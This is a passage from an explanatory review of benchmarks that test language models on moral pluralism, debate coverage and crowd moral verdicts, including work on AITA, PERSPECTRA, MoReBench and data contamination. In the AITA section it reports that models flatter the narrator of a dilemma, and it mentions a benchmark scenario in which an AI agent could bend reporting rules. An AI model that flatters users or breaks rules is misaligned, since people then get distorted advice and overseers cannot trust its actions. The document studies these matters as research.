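The same thing happens with moral topics. An expansion of the opinion that trophy hunting helps conservation also mentions benefits to local communities, which is another entry on the list. In the paragraph about schools, one of the texts on conformity says that teachers may assume a child with a diagnostic label is less capable, which a reader could reasonably call a fifth opinion.

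Kialo's duplicate rule doesn't prevent this, because two arguments can overlap without being duplicates. Money for conservation and money for villages could count as two arguments for trophy hunting, or as two examples of one argument about its economic benefits. The models also seem to make real mistakes, since people faced the same overlaps and still got more counts exactly right.

A better way to check the answer key would be to have several people independently count the opinions in each paragraph. If they agreed on 5 where the key has 4, the key would be wrong. If they disagreed, the question would have no single answer, and a model shouldn't lose points on it. A model's answer of 8 would clearly be an error only where people agreed with the key.

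Some of PERSPECTRA's topics, such as Marvel versus DC, aren't moral, so a researcher interested in ethics would have to recalculate the results for the moral topics alone. Nie and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference, but the models they tested are from 2024 and 2025. There seem to be no published scores for current models.

### Checking views by hand, or counting only sides

An older dataset, PERSPECTRUM, dealt with overlap by having people check which statements make the same point. In *Seeing Things from a Different Angle*, Chen, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) took claims and arguments from idebate, Debatewise and ProCon.org, and added paraphrases by paid workers and sentences from web searches. The dataset has 907 claims and 11,164 short statements, which they call perspectives. An expert checked every claim to make sure equivalent perspectives were in the same group. Equivalence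 depends on the claim, because two statements can make the same point about using animals for entertainment but different points about something else.

BERT scored an F1 of 63.7 out of 100 at deciding whether two perspectives were equivalent, and human experts scored 83.7. BERT scored 70.8 and the experts 90.9 at deciding whether a perspective supported or opposed the claim. BERT's results are only of historical interest. The human scores come from just ten claims, but they suggest that people agree more easily on which side an argument takes than on whether two arguments are the same, even when an expert has checked the groups of equivalent perspectives. *PerSphere* (2024) later used one perspective from each group to test search programs, so any mistakes in the grouping carried over.

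BERDS mostly avoids the question by counting sides instead of reasons. For BERDS, Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected 3,208 questions: 1,032 from Kialo and the rest from American opinion surveys and a collection of opposing arguments. About 91 percent of the Kialo questions have a yes-or-no answer. For these, the answer key contains the statement on the site and an opposite one that GPT-4 wrote. For the other Kialo questions, the key counts each answer on the site as a separate view, such as each proposed alternative to Twitter.

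BERDS tests search programs, which many chatbots use to find documents before they answer. A program succeeds on a question only if its first five 100-word passages together contain every view in the key. The best program overall succeeded on about 40 percent of questions, searching a large snapshot of the web. The best result with Wikipedia was about 18 percent.

Most of the web failures happened because the programs ranked passages with the missing views too low. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 results of several programs, the web passages covered every view for 89 percent of questions.

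The programs also favoured whichever side the query expressed. A search for "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" returned more passages agreeing with that claim than a search for the opposite claim did. If the same is true of moral questions, someone who asks a chatbot why euthanasia is wrong may get a one-sided answer because the search results were one-sided.

A small language model decided whether each passage contained a view. It matched human labels about as well as a second person did, with an F1 of 62.2 compared with 65.8, but people don't agree very reliably on this task.

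The two-sided key makes success easier to define but leaves out most of the debate. Two passages about euthanasia, one on the right to choose and one on the sanctity of life, would get full marks even if no passage mentioned pressure on disabled patients. Chen and Choi acknowledge that most of their questions have only two views and suggest that later work could include the reasons for each side.

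### Comparing a model's arguments with human ones

Researchers can also ask models to write arguments, rather than sort human ones, and compare the two sets. In an early attempt, *AI in the Gray*, Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues (2023) put about 2,800 Kialo topics to seven models. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, list pros and cons for each topic. The model's specialised vocabulary was about as varied as that of Kialo's users in nearly every subject, but clearly less varied in philosophy.

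This result doesn't show that ChatGPT missed philosophical arguments, because the measure counts distinct words of at least three syllables that appear in relatively few subjects, and someone can make a good point about killing and letting die in short words. Ghafouri and colleagues also caution that Kialo's users are probably a biased sample of people who think critically.

The study also found that ChatGPT worded opposing arguments differently. On abortion, it stated as fact that women have the right to control their own bodies, but introduced the opposing arguments as what some people or religious groups believe. It used such distancing phrases in 4 percent of the arguments that the study classed as authoritarian and 0.4 percent of those classed as libertarian. Both rates are low and the model is long out of date, but the example shows how a list with equal numbers of pros and cons can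 still favour one side, which a test that only counts views would miss.

*Argument Collapse*, a more recent paper, compares the arguments themselves. Even when asked for essays that were as varied as possible, a typical frontier model produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made in the New York Times debates. Five models together produced 73.9 percent. They produced 98.1 percent of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that a single writer had made. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, one writer argued that religious purification is a search for the sacred, and only one of the five models produced anything similar.

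Many of the models' arguments did not match any made by the human writers. These may still be good arguments, because the average debate had only about five writers, who could have missed some. A fixed list of human arguments is therefore more useful for finding arguments that a model omits than for judging the new ones it makes.

Two other recent tests take their lists from different groups of people. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) splits people's comments into claims that don't overlap, which addresses PERSPECTRA's main weakness, and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Models covered fewer claims when the user had revealed a belief. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,208 people chosen to be representative of the United States, which avoids the self-selection of a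 debate site. Across 60 questions, models' average coverage scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1.

### Reconstructing a moral argument

The links between premises and conclusions can also serve as an answer key. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) takes its arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model extracted the arguments, and expert reviewers kept about two-thirds of them. The tested models then had to supply the conclusion when given the premises, or the reverse.

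In one argument, a machine guarantees maximum pleasure but cuts its user off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. But refusing isn't irrational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable in themselves. The conclusion is that pleasure isn't the only thing of intrinsic value.

Twelve models got F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. To find out why the scores were low, Kierans and colleagues read the written reasoning of one model, Claude Opus 4.5. It engaged even with theories it might reject, and many of the lost points came from the form of the answers. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the answer key had only one. If one of four conclusions is right, recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.4. When the key put two claims in one sentence, such as that deception and breaking promises are wrong,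 models often stated them separately. The grader could match neither half to the whole, so the answer scored 0.

Kierans and colleagues next varied the instructions for five models. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply, its F1 on premise questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.49 to 0.67. But allowing only one conclusion reduced Gemini's score on conclusion questions to 0.20. When all five models received the same improved instructions, the average over both kinds of question rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

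They conclude that much of the apparent weakness came from format and framing. That seems right, although the number of premises isn't only a matter of format, because it also shows the model how finely the answer key divides the argument. In PERSPECTRA's counting task, the model has to work out that number itself. Both results are what one would expect if models often find the right material but divide it differently from the key. Still, format doesn't explain everything, since GPT-5.1 led the other models by about 0.09 under the shared instructions.

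It's also hard to know whether 0.58 is a poor score, because no people have taken this test and the model that graded it agreed only moderately with a human grader (kappa 0.52). PERSPECTRA's human scores are valuable because its counting results would look much worse for the models without them.

### When the debate is already in the training data

Kierans and colleagues also removed the encyclopedia passage from the questions about conclusions. Scores barely fell, and some rose. These famous arguments were apparently in the models' training data, so the test may partly measure memorization.

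Contamination happens when a model's training data includes test questions or close equivalents, though researchers have no agreed definition, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025). Tests built from debates are especially exposed to it because a public debate page often shows an argument together with the side it supports. In 2025, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* tested models on arguments that other researchers had collected from four debate portals in mid-2019, so the labels had been public for about six years.

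Debate pages can end up in a model's training data through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. But the Mozilla Foundation (2024) notes that Common Crawl favours English text and pages on heavily linked sites, that some sites block it, and that AI developers train on filtered versions of it. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a particular model was or wasn't trained on a particular debate.

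The usual check for contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words when it checked GPT-3. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches web-scale collections for exact text, and separates cases where the question and answer both appear from those where only the question does. For Kialo, that would distinguish an argument copied with its pro or con label from one copied without it. But these searches can miss rewordings, and they require access to the training data, which most leading developers don't publish.

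Rewording the test doesn't solve the problem either. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for texts that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in one programming test and for about three-quarters of the problems in another. The best standard method for removing such duplicates, OpenAI's check for GPT-4, looks for matching strings of 50 characters and removed no more than 6.5 percent of those they found.

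They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. When reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, roughly the natural rate in Olmo's data, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test stayed flat, which suggests the model had learned the style of the test rather than a general skill, although its scores on the related test were already close to chance. The experiments used logic, programming and reasoning questions, and the effect varied between tests, so its size for moral debates is unknown.

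What counts as cheating is also less clear in a moral debate. A model should learn the common arguments about trophy hunting, as a well-read person would, but learning one site's way of dividing them is a problem. A model that had memorized that Kialo lists conservation and local communities separately could give PERSPECTRA's expected count without understanding the arguments any better than a model that merged them. GPT-4o's rewording would keep a word search from finding the original sentences but wouldn't remove this advantage.

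Researchers could test for memorization by withholding part of the question, as Kierans and colleagues did. For example, they could hide the post that a Kialo reply answers and ask whether the reply is a pro or a con. A model that still scored well above 50 percent would be relying on memory or on clues in the reply's wording. Researchers could also use debates from after the model's training ended. Kialo users still start new debates, although a new one about abortion will mostly repeat old arguments.

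Changing the task can expose memorised answers too. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 model on the questions of an exam-style test. Its accuracy rose from 50 to 82 percent, but it did worse when it had to debate the questions. However, that test has known right answers, whereas the judge of a moral debate would have to rely on the quality of the arguments.

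Because a program assembles PERSPECTRA's counting and polarity questions from stored texts, researchers can easily take the precaution of shuffling the texts into new paragraphs for each new model. But Nie and colleagues have published the texts along with the opinions behind them, so future models may train on both.

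## Tests that compare models with crowd verdicts

PERSPECTRA's answer key records which opinions are distinct and which side each one takes, but not which side is right. On the Reddit forum AmITheAsshole (AITA), users judge who was in the wrong in personal conflicts. Researchers can show a model the same conflict and check whether it agrees with the crowd's verdict.

### How AmITheAsshole reaches a verdict

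Someone posts an account of a conflict, and other users reply with a judgment and usually some reasons. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which uses AITA posts as test material, defines the five labels roughly like this:

| Label | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| YTA ("You're the Asshole") | The poster |
| NTA ("Not the Asshole") | The other party, not the poster |
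| ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here") | Both |
| NAH ("No Assholes Here") | Neither |
| INFO | The post omits something that would decide the matter |

Readers upvote comments, and the forum gives the post the label from the most upvoted one. A funny comment can decide the official verdict even if most commenters disagreed with it. Researchers often count the labels in the comments instead, so that each comment counts as one vote.

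Scruples, a dataset from 2021, turns vote counts into labels. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an entry in which the poster saw a homeless man in a wheelchair asking smokers for cigarettes and walked down a flight of stairs to avoid him. Seven votes went against the other party and four against the poster, so the dataset labels the other party as in the wrong. But some of the seven voters may have written NTA ("not the asshole") only because they thought the poster was free to walk away, without thinking that the man in the wheelchair did anything wrong.

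Eleven votes are also very few. If the forum's users were evenly divided, more than half of random samples of 11 users would split 7 to 4 or more unevenly.

Commenters can read one another's judgments before giving their own, so their votes aren't independent. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, had 2,159 people judge dilemmas from AITA. Some then saw what share of the forum's commenters had agreed with them, but no arguments, and everyone judged again. People who saw the split changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent for people who did an unrelated task. Forum users see comments rather than percentages, so the effect there may be larger or smaller. Still, an 80-to-20 vote is probably weaker evidence than 100 independent judgments with the same split would be.

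The crowd also hears only the poster's side and may sympathise more with some posters than with others. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) examines whether commenters show more understanding towards posters of their own gender or a similar age.

### What a majority label leaves out

Suppose 100 people comment on a post and 55 of them blame the poster. A dataset that keeps only the majority verdict stores the label "wrong", as it would if 99 had blamed the poster.

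On this post, a model that always answers "wrong" scores 100 percent, while one that answers "wrong" 55 percent of the time, as distributional pluralism requires, scores only 55 percent. The test therefore rewards answers that don't reflect the disagreement among voters. The label could also change with a different set of voters. If 55 percent of all the forum's users would blame the poster, another random sample of 100 would fail to produce a majority for "wrong" about 18 percent of the time.

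Even the majority verdict can depend on how researchers group the labels. Suppose 30 commenters write YTA, 25 write ESH and 45 write NTA. If researchers count each label separately, NTA is the most common and the poster is innocent. Chen and colleagues combine YTA with ESH because both blame the poster, which makes the poster guilty by 55 to 45. Neither method is obviously wrong, since a commenter who blames everyone partly agrees with both the YTA and the NTA commenters.

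### The pluralistic moral gap

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) kept the full split of verdicts on each post. They collected 22,451 AITA posts from the second half of 2024 and the direct replies to them. They used only YTA and NTA verdicts, which made up 98.6 percent of the judgments.

Models mostly agreed with commenters when over 90 percent had sided with the poster, but much less when over 90 percent had condemned the poster. Russo and colleagues attributed this difference to flattery of the narrator, so they tested models on retellings instead of the original posts. GPT-4o-mini retold each story without the forum's typical framing, and the difference nearly disappeared. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the threads, the researchers then kept only the 7.2 percent of retellings that GPT-4o-mini never identified as AITA material in three attempts.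 This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma on average.

For each dilemma, they asked a model for a verdict and a reason as many times as there were human judgments. They measured closeness by:

difference = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|

If 45 percent of commenters accept the act and the model accepts it in 90 percent of its answers, the difference is 45 percentage points. This table gives the average differences for OpenAI's models, for a "council" that draws its answers from all the models tested, and for the remedy that the researchers propose:

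| | All dilemmas | Most divided dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 23 to 25 | About 34 |
| Council of models | 22 | 31 |
| Dynamic Moral Profiling | 8 | 5 |

Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models did somewhat worse than OpenAI's. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are out of date. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't help, which suggests that demographic differences weren't the main cause of the gap.

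The averages over all dilemmas are, by themselves, a poor measure of how well a model predicts the majority's verdict. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at five levels of consensus, from near-even splits to near-unanimity. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would therefore have an average difference of about 25 points, ranging from 45 on the most divided dilemmas to 5 on the least divided. Choosing verdicts by coin flip would also give an average of about 25, but the difference would be about 5 on the most divided dilemmas and 45 on the least divided.

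Models matched people well where people agreed, and became less accurate as disagreement grew. On the most divided dilemmas, they often gave the same verdict nearly every time. Flipping a coin would have missed the human split on those dilemmas by only about 8 points, far less than any of the models did. Matching a split therefore doesn't show that a model understands why people disagree. Testing that also requires looking at the reasons behind the verdicts.

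### Which values models neglect

Russo and colleagues used a program to extract the values mentioned in the reasons, such as honesty or a brother's emotional well-being. They grouped the 3,783 resulting expressions into 60 values, and five people checked the groups.

Nine of the ten values that models mentioned most often were also in people's top ten. But the models' top ten made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2 percent of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. For example, when someone asks whether they must pay for a brother's graduate school, a model is likely to answer that it's their money and their choice, while commenters bring up a wider range of concerns.

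Relative to people, models most neglected inclusivity, convenience, communication and protection. This ranking is tentative, because protection and several other values near the top don't appear in the paper's list of 60 values. The finding that models concentrate on a few values is firmer.

### Sampling values to restore disagreement

The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model a different set of values each time it answers. It works in four steps:

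1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons across the whole dataset.
2. For each topic, draw a distribution of values from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of proportions. It centres on the overall frequencies, and a parameter α controls how far a topic can depart from them.
3. From the topic's distribution, sample one profile for each human judgment, for example one that puts most weight on family and some on responsibility.
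4. Tell the model to judge the dilemma entirely by that profile, and repeat with the next profile.

The average difference fell from 22 points to 8 with the profiles, even though they don't contain the verdict and a model could have kept its original judgment and changed only the reasons. Neither flipping a coin nor knowing the majority verdict in every case could produce that drop, so the profiles must do more than add randomness. The share of the top ten values also fell, from 81.6 to 51.3 percent. Profiles made from the six broad concerns of moral foundations theory gave no improvement.

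Some of the gain may come from fitting the method to the data. The 8-point difference came from the best setting, α = 10, while α = 1 gave 18 points and α = 50 gave 14. On 300 new AITA dilemmas, the method still reduced the difference from 24 points to 11. The 5-point difference on the most divided dilemmas is harder to explain, because even a model whose probability of giving each verdict exactly matched the human share would be off by about 7 points on average over 32 independent answers, by chance. The 5-point result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

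Because a person who asks for advice sees one answer rather than 32, Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single response, which is closer to Overton pluralism. One hundred people compared these merged responses with ordinary ones on five dilemmas each. They rated the merged responses as more pluralistic (4.46 against 4.11 out of 7) but preferred them only 51.6 percent of the time. In 500 comparisons, a split this far from even would often occur by chance if people had no preference.

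### How the question changes the verdict

A model's agreement with the crowd also depends on how researchers present the dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025 in several versions. Small irrelevant edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about the same share as when a model judged the same post again. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 percent.

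In one post, someone questioned their girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced the post's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed the poster. Defending oneself can be evidence of a bad attitude, so this change isn't clearly a mistake. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8 percent of verdicts on the unedited posts, which is much harder to defend.

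Removing the request for a label had the largest effect. Models blamed only the poster in 38.2 percent of cases when they had to choose a label, but in 9.2 percent when they got just the story and could reply freely. The 9.2 percent figure is rough because another model sorted the free replies into labels, a task on which two people agreed only moderately (kappa 0.57). Still, a high score on a forced choice may be a weak predictor of what a chatbot tells a user who describes a family quarrel.

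Given these results, some of the gap that Russo and colleagues found may come from a change of narrator. Their commenters had read first-person posts, while the models read GPT-4o-mini's retellings, and the examples in the paper are in the third person. A check showed that readers took the same basic facts from both versions, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the narrator, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings kept the facts too.

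The standard a model is tested against depends on which crowd sets it. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) avoided Reddit, whose users are disproportionately American. They cite earlier work which concluded that AITA largely fits US values. Instead, they took 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which three guests advise listeners. In one dilemma, a woman's partner keeps meeting his ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when asked.

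This test compares the actions that the panel and the model recommended or advised against, rather than their verdicts. One score is the share of the actions both discussed on which they took the same position. If both discussed the same three actions and agreed about two, the score is 2/3, whatever else each suggested. A second score also counts the suggestions that only one of them made.

A small Mistral model agreed with the panels more than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash did, so agreement with a crowd doesn't simply rise with general ability. The panels aren't a neutral sample of Danes, because producers choose entertaining dilemmas and, as Kostiuk and colleagues note, guests may avoid controversial opinions on the air.

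### Three datasets behind many others

AITA's influence extends well beyond tests that use its verdicts directly. Clausen and colleagues reviewed 45 datasets for assessing models' moral judgment and traced which ones reuse others. They write that the vast majority derive from ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, the collection of rules that supplied most of Delphi's training examples. Their table supports a smaller share, slightly more than half. It lists 18 of the 45 as independent, and three of the rest seem to share a separate set of stories, which leaves 24, including the three originals.

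All three originals rely mainly on Reddit and paid crowdworkers. For ETHICS, workers in North America and Great Britain wrote short scenarios meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology (the view that morality consists of duties), virtue ethics and justice. In one justice item, needing to buy a boat is labeled an unreasonable basis for deserving a government check. In a utilitarianism item, someone climbs onto a roof, and the correct answer is that a clear view is more pleasant than a cloudy one. Clausen and colleagues object that such items test common sense, taste or etiquette more than any moral theory. That seems right about the roof item, since a person could reject utilitarianism and still prefer the clear view.

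New tests that reuse this data inherit these weaknesses and make them harder to see. The exam collection MMLU includes scenarios from ETHICS and has models judge which acts are wrong by ordinary American standards in 2020. OpenAI's translated version keeps the American standards in its French and German questions, so a model can do well on the German test without having learned anything about German norms.

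### From crowd judgment to moral truth

Many of these datasets measure a model's "accuracy" against human labels. Clausen and colleagues argue that this term carries the normative assumption that a model is right when it mirrors people, and they recommend "agreement" instead. *Position* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a model's answers reflect human values from whether it can identify correct moral principles and apply them. The distinction matters in practice because Snoswell and colleagues found that 75 percent of the papers they surveyed compared models with some reference standard.

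Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes, is the best argument for treating a crowd's verdict as evidence of what is right. If a question has a right answer, and each of 101 people independently has a 60 percent chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each person's chance is only 40 percent, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time. A larger crowd makes either result more certain.

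AITA's crowd doesn't clearly meet the theorem's conditions. Its members read the same one-sided story and one another's comments, so they are likely to make the same errors. Whether they do better than chance is also disputed, and counting more of their votes can't settle it. Snoswell and colleagues go further and argue that most complex moral problems have no ground truth to measure models against, because reasonable people can disagree about them.

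They also point out that majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three people judge whether Dana wronged a friend by missing a wedding. All three accept that she did so if she had promised to go and the promise was binding:

| | Dana promised | The promise was binding | Dana did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

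Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would get a perfect score even though its answers were inconsistent.

Clausen and colleagues prefer to measure consistency and certainty. Consistency can mean that a model gives the same verdict when someone rewords a scenario, or that its verdicts follow from a principle it was told to apply. Certainty is how firm the model's verdict is, which researchers can compare with how much moral theories, or people, disagree about the case.

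Consistency tests let researchers detect some errors without knowing the right answers. If a model reverses its verdict on 20 of 100 reworded dilemmas, and the rewording changed nothing morally relevant, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong on any theory that gives each dilemma one answer. But a model that finds every act acceptable is perfectly consistent, and so is one that always applies a cruel principle. Tests of certainty have the same limitation, since a model can be confident and wrong. If researchers judge a model's certainty against disagreement among people, they still need a crowd, which Clausen and colleagues say should represent the relevant population.

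Crowd agreement remains useful evidence of shared norms. If 97 percent of commenters condemn reading a partner's diary, a chatbot answer that raises no objection has probably left out that the partner would resent it. Someone asking for advice needs to know that, even if the crowd is wrong about the ethics. When the crowd splits 55 to 45, a model can mainly learn that people disagree. It makes sense to test models for consistency on every case, but to penalise disagreement with the crowd mostly where the crowd is large and nearly unanimous.

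### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) describes a 1,000-scenario benchmark that grades how a model reasons instead of which verdict it reaches. In some scenarios, a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI has to act. For example, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

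Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these scenarios, at least 20 per scenario. They weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed and edited each list. A language model then checks which criteria a response meets. Its labels matched experts' labels fairly well, with an F1 of at least 76 out of 100 for every group of responses tested.

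The criteria seem to allow different conclusions. On 30 scenarios, experts wrote good arguments for opposite choices, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. A majority label would have marked one side wrong in each scenario. The scores are also a reason for caution about low results for models, because even arguments that experts had written to be good fell well short of meeting all the criteria.

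The researchers graded the reasoning that models produced before their final answers, or a summary of it where companies hid the original. Models from 2025 satisfied about 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations against one another.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this result is too pessimistic. The experts had listed everything a good analysis should contain, while the models had only answered the question. When Zhu and Lazar gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the experts' task, the models' lists covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of what the experts' lists contained, compared with 68 to 72 percent for the same models' ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's own rule about how general criteria should be.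 Rewriting those lists raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

This is good evidence that models know most of the considerations that experts think are relevant, but weaker evidence that they reason well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86.2 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 53.5. Either small models reason about ethics almost as well as large ones, or listing considerations is easier than reasoning about them. Zhu and Lazar distinguish listing considerations from organising them into a sound argument.

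The criteria still reflect the judgment of MoReBench's 53 experts, whose average age was 39. Of these experts, 74 percent were men, and about 83 percent came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. They are better trained than AITA's commenters, and because they had to spell out their standards, a critic can challenge a single criterion or its weight. But the second expert edited the first one's list instead of writing a separate one, so the procedure doesn't show how much two experts working independently would have agreed. A Confucian scholar might have given more weight to what the sick children's doctors owe their teachers and superiors, but a model that raised this would get no credit unless one of the experts had listed it.

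## What debate data shows about pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism, Overton, steerable and distributional, which need different data. Overton pluralism requires a complete list of views and a way to decide which are reasonable. Steerable pluralism requires knowing what people with the chosen values think, and distributional pluralism requires knowing how common each view is in a particular population. Debate archives contain many of the views, but little information about who holds them and almost nothing reliable about how common they are.

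### Equal columns and an 85-to-15 survey

Suppose a Kialo tree on whether to ban trophy hunting has 20 arguments for a ban and 20 against, while a representative survey finds 85 percent of adults for a ban and 15 percent against. A common measure of the gap is total variation distance, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define as:

distance = ½ × Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

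P and Q are the two distributions. A distance of 0 means they are identical, and 1 means they have no answer in common. Here the distance is ½ × (|0.50 − 0.85| + |0.50 − 0.15|), or 0.35. A model that copied the tree's proportions would oppose the ban in half of its answers, 35 percentage points more often than the public does.

The tree's 40 arguments may still include everything that leads people to their views, in which case a model that used them all could give a complete answer. Conversely, a model can match the survey while giving only two reasons. If it calls trophy hunting cruel in 85 percent of its answers and says in the other 15 percent that hunting fees pay for conservation, its distance from the survey is 0.

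Taking the reasons from Kialo and the proportions from the survey corrects the weight given to each side, but not the weight given to each reason. Suppose Kialo has three arguments for a ban and one against, and 85 percent of people in the survey favour a ban. A developer might divide that 85 percent equally, assigning about 28 percent to each argument for the ban. But if 70 percent of people favour a ban mainly because of cruelty, 10 percent because of the risk to endangered species, and 5 percent because they find trophies distasteful, the distance between the model and the public is 0 when measured over sides and 0.42 when measured over reasons. Correcting the weights on reasons would require asking a sample of people for their reasons.

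### Which views are missing, and which are reasonable

It is hard to tell how many arguments a long list has missed. Statisticians sometimes use the items that occur only once in a sample to estimate what it has missed. By the Good–Turing estimate, if 100 comments each make one argument, and 20 of those arguments appear in only one comment, there is roughly a 20 percent chance that the next comment will contain a new argument. This method doesn't work for Kialo, which removes duplicates, but it can be applied to Reddit threads, which keep them. Even on Reddit, the estimate covers only arguments that users of the same forum would make, and people may avoid repeating arguments they have already read in the thread.

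Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Kialo's moderators don't check for either, so a claim can pass even if almost nobody believes it.

A developer who includes too many views can create false balance, where a model presents a fringe view as equal to a widely held one. Kialo's pro and con columns make this mistake easy. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. In the trophy hunting case, a model could give the arguments on both sides and add that 85 percent of adults favour a ban, but it would need the survey for that figure.

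Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity as well as coverage. Validity is the share of the model's views that are on the reference list. If the list has six views and the model gives ten, five of which match, coverage is 5/6 and validity is 5/10. Measuring both stops a model from improving its result just by adding more views. Low validity is hard to interpret when the list comes from a single debate site, because many people may hold some of the five extra views even if no user posted them.

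Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by collecting views from a representative US sample. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three questions, voted on at least ten opinions by other people, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own perspective. Software grouped people who voted alike. A model counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. This measure relies on the people who hold a view to judge whether an answer represents it, and no debate archive records that judgment.

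On gun control, they found six views. An answer that reflected only the call for stricter laws (61 percent of participants) and a mixed position (5 percent) would cover two of the six and score 0.33. They also report a score that weights each view by how many people hold it, which would give the same answer 0.66. Pooling the eight models, so that a view counted as covered if any of them had covered it, raised the unweighted score to only 0.69.

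These small groups are a weak point. Each of the 1,208 people answered three of the 60 questions, so each question had about 60 respondents, and a view held by 5 percent of them depends on about three people. If one of those three had answered differently, the model might have failed to cover that view. A Kialo tree on gun control would probably contain many more than six arguments, but it wouldn't show who believes them.

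### Steering a model towards a group's values

A developer who wants a model to answer as a Catholic or a socialist has to know what Catholics or socialists think, but debate archives rarely record whether a writer is either one. The value labels in collections such as Touché23-ValueEval describe the arguments, not the people who wrote them. Debate data can help a model learn to argue from tradition, or to defend an assigned side as DEBATunE did, but it provides little evidence that the model's arguments resemble what traditional people believe.

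It isn't enough for the model's answers to change when a user names a group. Wu and Bodhwani propose checking whether they get closer to the group's real answers:

improvement = distance(default answers, group's answers) − distance(steered answers, group's answers)

Suppose 60 percent of Catholics in some country oppose euthanasia. A model opposes it in 40 percent of its answers by default, and in 95 percent when told to answer as a Catholic. The instruction moves the model in the right direction but too far, so its distance from Catholic opinion grows from 0.20 to 0.35, which counts as an improvement of −0.15.

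Training on debates could easily cause this kind of overshoot, because Catholics who are unsure about euthanasia are probably less likely to argue about it online. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories can lead a model to stereotype the people in them. The developer needs the 60 percent figure to detect the overshoot, and that figure has to come from a survey.

### Choosing a population to match

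Self-selection, described earlier, is the main difficulty with using debate data for distributional pluralism, and a larger archive doesn't fix it. Even with perfect sampling, someone has to choose which population to sample. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whose distribution a general chatbot used around the world should match. They add that a distributional model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless the developer first limits the answers to reasonable ones.

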